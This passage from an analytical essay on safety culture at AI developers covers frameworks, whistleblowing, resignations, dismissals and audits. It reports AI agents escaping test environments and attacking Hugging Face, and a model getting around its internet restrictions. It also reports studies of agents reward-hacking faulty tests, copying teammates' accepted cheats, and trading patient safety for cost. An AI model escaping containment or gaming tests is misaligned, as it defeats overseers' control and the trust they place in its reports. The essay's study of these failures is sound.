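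These frameworks also leave much of the enforcement to the executives whose products they would delay. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes, and that xAI has nobody with defined authority to make such decisions. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its framework and commits to outside reviews of whether it follows the procedures. Few of the frameworks' thresholds are numerical, so staff and outsiders could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

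In August 2026 OpenAI also moved some of the people who apply these rules, splitting up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and giving its work to other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the reasonable defence that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with engineers can influence the design. But those specialists may then answer to a line manager who has a launch date to meet. Boeing moved its safety approvers out of the design teams for that reason.

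### What the index can and cannot measure

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and no company scored higher than a C+. Its researchers conclude that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Their main evidence is that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements about safety that conflict with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is a fair reason to distrust the statements, but it compares one kind of public conduct with another and doesn't show how closely engineers follow the framework when they test a model.

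The grades mostly reflect documents and disclosure. The institute says it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. A developer that publishes detailed policies can therefore outscore one that is more careful but secretive. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before most of that year's incidents, resignations and dismissals.

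The institute rated each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 against 29 criteria, drawn partly from international standards. The scores are useful because they separate the stages of handling a warning.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
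| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Coverage of AI dangers | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The other five companies scored 1 or less overall. The four in the table do better at inviting reports than at dealing with them, a weakness Boeing shared. None promised to watch for retaliation in the year after an investigation. However, the institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some scores may understate what the companies do.

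Meta's case shows that a written policy can reveal little about how a company treats its critics. Its scores are respectable, yet it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir about the company. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The memoir is about Facebook rather than AI, but the case could also discourage staff who work on Meta's models from speaking out.

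Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, gave up his stock so he could speak freely. After press reports that May, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not cancel anyone's vested stock. That July, Anthropic renounced such clauses in severance agreements.

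### What Europe and California require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its measures asks companies that sign to promote a "healthy risk culture". The examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Other examples are telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and using anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Together, the examples cover most of the influences on safety behaviour in other industries, but a company can meet the measure in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

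California's law is narrower but easier to enforce. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These updates address a common reason employees stay silent, the belief that nothing will happen if they report.

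The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work may not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists or independent testers. Unlike American car safety law, it offers whistleblowers no share of any fine, so a researcher who reports a danger could lose millions of dollars in stock and gain nothing.

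### Resignations and the people who stay

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo and three other people known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, and all four left within months. Employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt, so the influence of colleagues on those who signed is hard to separate from their financial interest.

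Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat" to "shiny products". He also complained that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of its total. If so, part of the problem was resources rather than attitudes. *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* (The Decoder) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that by that August only about 16 of some 30 researchers working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained.

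In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, also left. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September was unusual because current colleagues supported him in public. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,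 agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

These posts suggest that at least some senior people at Anthropic can voice alarm without losing their jobs. They also show that concern about harm does not necessarily slow the work, which Marks attributed to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In the decision rule for shortcuts, concern about harm deters a breach because the worker can prevent the harm by complying. But a researcher who expects a rival to build the same system anyway has less reason to think refusing would help.

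More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing alongside so many others is much safer than objecting alone, and the letter asked the US government to act, so signers did not have to defy their employers. It may still have changed what signers believed about each other, because someone who had privately wanted a slower pace could now see how many colleagues at the same company agreed.

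Staff may have more influence at frontier AI developers than in most industries because they are so hard to replace. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that developers fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people. The competition for staff that produced stock awards of $1.5 million therefore also lets employees apply pressure by threatening to leave, though the threat is most credible from people willing to give up the stock.

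In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to use that threat. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already left. Departures deprive a developer of scarce skills and attract public attention, but they also change who remains. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to an unsafe release. A team of ten, picked at random, has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If half of the 100 leave, the chance falls to about 42%. Asch's experiments suggest that losing a team's only objector could matter a lot.

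Some departing researchers stay in the industry. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both moved to Anthropic in 2024. Such moves, like those of honest financial advisers, can make the more cautious company more cautious and the other less so, without changing the number of cautious people in the industry.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that examined the incident.

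OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, one of the three, says the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that such communication was part of his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing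 the ability to monitor what its models think.

There is some support for each side. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that only weeks before, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. That is evidence against a general ban on criticism. Model designs are also a real commercial secret, and Anthropic excludes them from what its own staff may share with METR. But a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how it treats uncritical employees who share similar information, so this possibility cannot be ruled out.

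The dismissals affect other employees the same way whoever is right, because employees can't see the evidence and have to guess which conduct the three were dismissed for. People who guess wrongly may stop talking to outside testers altogether. Wang said her former colleagues would take that message from the dismissals. A written explanation to the researchers, or a review by someone outside the company, would have made the limits clearer.

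The researchers feared that OpenAI would also use the case to pull back from outside scrutiny. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but thinks it falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

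### Caution that costs something

Developers have also taken precautions that delayed their work or cost them money. OpenAI describes the clearest example in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. Eleven days is a long time when competing companies release new models every few weeks. Unlike a pledge, a pause also uses up expensive computing time, though a company can use some of the machines for other work.

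The cause of the pause is less clear. The Hugging Face attack had already brought OpenAI heavy criticism, and another escape would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to stop after something had gone wrong and while many people were watching, whereas the pledges in the early safety frameworks were meant to stop a company before anything went wrong.

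Anthropic gave up a US Defense Department contract in early 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The decision cost Anthropic revenue, but the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than how carefully it builds its systems. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1, which The Standard reports was unreliable and often ignored instructions. This is weaker evidence of caution because customers would not have wanted such a model.

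### No published survey of staff

People who resign publicly are an unrepresentative group of employees. Contented employees rarely publish their reasons for staying, and frightened ones say nothing. Public resignations also come disproportionately from researchers with a reputation and enough money to leave, so they reveal little about the engineers who prepare most releases. Fewer public complaints need not mean a safer company, just as fewer recorded errors need not mean a safer hospital ward.

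Testimony also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so more than four in five of its staff joined during that period. If the early employees shared norms, most current staff either learned them from others or never learned them.

An anonymous survey of all staff would fill much of this gap. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a developer to run such a survey and have at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute mentions no such survey in its entries for the nine companies, and no frontier developer appears to have published a safety climate survey. Some may have run one privately, as Boeing did with its safety approvers in 2016.

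## Which lessons carry over to AI development

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and called on AI developers to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports". His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, is unusual because he helped write the rules he now considers inadequate. According to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

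### Robinson's essay and the replies

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He says this worked well for chatbots but not for AI agents that act in the world. He wants the kind of redundancy airports have, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash, and thinks government should require it.

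Redundant checks work only if they can fail separately. Suppose three people inspect a test environment before a model runs in it, and each misses one fault in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault one time in a million. But if one time in 1,000 they all rush to meet the same launch date and let the fault through, they will miss it about 1,000 times as often, and adding a fourth inspector with the same deadline would hardly help.

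Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports two demands from Robinson's essay. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields because, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues had ever kept aircraft or reactors safe. He also wants new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and is working more with outside evaluators.

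Zvi Mowshowitz collected other reactions on his blog, thezvi. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this by releasing systems and seeing what happened.

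Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping to spread the idea. He accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up sales without teaching anyone much. His distinction is a better guide than a general rule for or against trial and error. Aviation learned a great deal from crashes, but the industry survived each one and could learn from it. roon's argument works for the next generation of AI only if its failures are also survivable. Slower releases would not be enough, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

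Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that rules fail without a culture that respects their purpose, since people determined to game a rule will find a way. But he thinks the culture Robinson wants would have suited the systems of six months earlier and would not be enough for AI far more capable than people. A reactor crew knows what a safe reactor looks like and has to keep it safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make such an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Robinson largely accepts this, so he asks for new science as well as better habits.

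### Feedback, standards, exposure and routine

Pilots and reactor operators have advantages that AI developers may lack. They get frequent feedback, agree on what counts as a failure, share the danger and repeat the same tasks.

AI staff now get more feedback on safety than they once did, which weakens the sceptics' argument that the worst dangers are too rare or too far in the future to sustain a safety culture. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts. A safeguard that halved the rate would leave about 75, a difference too large to be chance.

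Small failures may still be a poor guide to large ones, as injuries were at Texas City. A developer could greatly reduce clumsy escape attempts and still learn little about a model that behaves well only in tests. Robinson warns that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after release.

Agreement on standards is harder to reach in AI, even among people who want developers to be more careful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is ordinary enough for the lessons of Chernobyl and Challenger to apply, and rejects the focus on existential risk as a distraction. Mowshowitz thinks existential risk is the main reason to worry. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Robinson joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the pessimists, and is no longer sure that the arguments for catastrophe are wrong. Reactor operators can agree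 that a meltdown would be bad without settling a dispute like this. AI developers can still agree on narrower standards, such as blocking a model's access to the internet during a test.

Pilots also die in their own crashes, while an engineer isn't the victim when their AI agents break into another company. But personal risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe work. Miners at Shirley Basin and Navajo were in danger themselves, yet had very poor injury records before their employers introduced trading stamps. Surgical teams in Norway had fewer complications after adopting a checklist, though their patients were the ones at risk.

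The lack of repetition is a more serious obstacle. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years averaged one every three or four months, while a short-haul pilot can make 12 flights in a week or two. Research also keeps changing, so a checklist for the last model may omit the new model's main danger. But some of the work repeats, including setting up test environments, blocking internet access and recording who approved a run. In one failure Robinson cites, a model got around its internet restrictions, and a routine check might catch some faults of that kind.

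Sceptics also expect borrowed procedures to become symbolic. If a developer adopts expensive routines that don't fit its work and that it can't rehearse against simulated failures, they argue, staff will learn to follow them only for show and may start ignoring useful rules too. Kroll and colleagues believe the old lessons apply, but they warn of the same problem. Ontario's disappointing results with the surgical checklist give this worry some support.

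The objection is weaker against practices that don't require anyone to know the right steps in advance. Airlines train co-pilots to challenge captains because crews meet situations that no checklist covers. Researchers could practise this too, for example by having a junior engineer argue in a rehearsal that a launch should stop. Kroll and colleagues also recommend rewarding "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything. If their criticism never changes a decision, rewarding them is just another symbolic practice.

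### Drift that follows the rules

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, go further than Robinson, arguing that an AI company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. They identify four conditions that make this likely and illustrate them with three disasters.

| Condition | Example from an older industry | What they see in AI development |
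|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Challenger's launch schedule | Competition between developers and between countries |
| False assurance from success | Earlier shuttle flights that returned safely | Models that pass tests and cause no disaster after release |
| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Unreported workarounds before Three Mile Island | Safety teams whose findings can't change a launch |
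| Weak outside oversight | Boeing staff certifying the 737 MAX | Companies that write and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The three disasters were chosen because investigators had documented them well, so they are useful for explaining how drift works. They are poor evidence of how dangerous drift is, because all three are failures. Suppose the four conditions had no effect on safety. If 90% of organisations under commercial pressure had them anyway, the chance that three unrelated disasters would all occur at organisations with the conditions would be 73% (0.9³). If only 20% had them, the chance would be below 1%. The comparison therefore needs to include organisations that did not fail.

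Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Drift is therefore not peculiar to NASA, but the more common it is, the less it helps predict which organisation will have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases don't show how often drift ends in failure.

The three cases also differ in how well they support the claim that drift happens within the rules. Challenger fits best, since NASA recorded and approved each relaxation of its standards. Operators at Three Mile Island said they relied on informal workarounds that had moved far from the formal procedures. The 737 MAX fits only partly, because Boeing assessed and approved each design change but admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software. Stricter enforcement could have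 helped at Three Mile Island and Boeing.

Barkett and colleagues concede that resignations and weaker safety frameworks at AI companies are consistent with both drift and learning under difficult conditions. They sensibly propose distinguishing the two by what prompts a company to revise its framework, which should be new safety information if it is learning and competitors' actions if it is drifting. By this test, the retreat from pledges to pause looks more like drift, because Anthropic and OpenAI both justified looser commitments by pointing to rivals. OpenAI's pauses in training look more like learning, since they followed safety failures.

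However, the companies announced their retreat from those pledges and argued for it, so it may be closer to a risk taken knowingly than to drift. If so, naming the problem in staff training, as Barkett and colleagues recommend, would do little about it.

They doubt that more rules alone would be enough, though several of their remedies are written rules about who decides and who must prove what. One would require a written answer to any safety objection. Another would let a new model advance to wider use only after evidence that it was safe, not because nobody had proved it dangerous. Both rules would have helped the Challenger engineers.

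### Remedies from other industries

Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of stock would remove an obvious conflict of interest. It would also be cheap, since replacing an average of $1.5 million in stock for each of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, little more than 1% of what OpenAI awards all its staff. The New England loan officers are good evidence for this proposal, because those on a fixed salary kept using warning signs that those on a volume bonus ignored.

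Critics of paying evaluators in cash rather than stock argue that an evaluator who stops a launch at personal expense is more convincing, and that colleagues will trust someone who shares their stake in the company. Peach Bottom gives the second argument some support, since operators there resented the engineers sent to improve their conduct. But if a company believes its evaluators only when they lose money, giving them stock won't solve the underlying problem. A more important limit of cash pay is that evaluators usually advise executives, who would still own stock and make the decision.

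Barkett and colleagues also want safety staff to report outside the product line and have the power to delay a release. The evidence for this comes mostly from accident inquiries, such as those into BP and Boeing, rather than comparisons between firms. A developer could keep most safety specialists in product teams, so that they still influence design, and give final approval to someone whose pay and promotion those teams don't control.

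Barkett and colleagues also recommend confidential incident reporting. This has better evidence behind it, at least as a way to get people to report, because aviation schemes in the United States and Denmark greatly increased the number of reports. Protecting reporters would be harder in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them, but perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular training run. A useful report might also reveal a trade secret. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers over what they had told an outsider, staff would probably want written permission to use such a system before trusting it. Logs already record much of what models do, so reports would be most valuable for what they don't record, such as a manager asking somebody to skip a test.

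A peer-review body modelled on the American nuclear operators' institute would face a different problem. When electric utilities founded the institute, they mostly served separate regions, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without gaining a competitive advantage. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Like the utilities, they could all suffer from one company's accident, but they could also gain from a rival's embarrassment. A review body could employ its own inspectors, but it would then lose people with current experience. It would also lack the support of a strong regulator. The nuclear institute had the backing of one that could close a plant, and no American regulator yet has comparable power over AI developers. Regulation like that of nuclear power and aviation, which Robinson calls for, would fill that gap.

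Outside auditing is a more developed idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models, using internal records and interviews with staff. They would assess slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review a company again after a serious incident or new release, and monitor its systems continuously in between. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, the second relies less on what the company says, and the upper two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

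An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those whom factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence for the independence rules that Brundage and colleagues want, which include barring companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

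Evidence from smoke inspections is weaker support for the claim that auditors can improve a culture, because a second inspector can measure smoke again but can't so easily check whether staff feel free to object. The closest precedent is the Dutch central bank's examinations of boardrooms, which have little independent evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become box-ticking. An auditor could reduce that risk by comparing records with interviews, for example by asking evaluators what happened the last time they recommended a delay.

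### AI agents as colleagues

Some of the colleagues in AI development are AI systems, which has no precedent in airlines or refineries. Teams of AI agents now write software together and build on each other's work, and they can pass on bad habits as they do.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy particular tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

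That gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from teammates working on the same problem and some problems may be easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

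Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated in Vaid's tests. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept.

Agents who copy a cheat may be learning a method from it or learning that the system tolerates cheating. Vaid separated these explanations better than studies of financial advisers could, by showing agents the same code with different labels. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But most agents still copied, probably in part because the cheat was the only code they had seen pass. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

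A single sentence about how work would be judged led many more agents to cheat, even when they had no cheating colleague to copy. Of 68 agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 whose instructions didn't mention acceptance. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so the agents were evidently responding to what the system rewarded.

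Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore suggests that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the work.

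Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a failure in which each agent does its own part and nobody checks the whole. They asked either one agent or a team of a project manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and sending the other 73 patients home at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

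Teams generally chose to save money at patients' expense more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, but with two less capable models the gap was 5 points or less. The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of each gain came from agents testing the finished software, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

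| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both the document and the lead | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Naming a safety lead helped, though unevenly across models, and adding the document made the result more reliable. The document seems to have made agents choose more cautiously but not test more, so the rule and the safety lead helped in different ways. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap.

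The explanation fits a second task less well. When agents built a news recommender, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether they had tested the software or ignored a problem.

Neither study is evidence about how people behave, because neither included human participants. The agents had no salary to protect or friends to disappoint, and those in each team ran on the same model, so they probably shared the same weaknesses. They also learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people conforming, so if they behave like Asch's students, they may be imitating those descriptions rather than conforming for the same reasons. In Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for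 agents who had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, but an employer can't erase what a crew has learned this way.

The findings still matter for AI developers' own safety practices, because their staff decide what agents see, which tests count and when to accept work. An engineer who approves an agent's shortcut to meet a deadline may also give every other agent on the project an example to copy.
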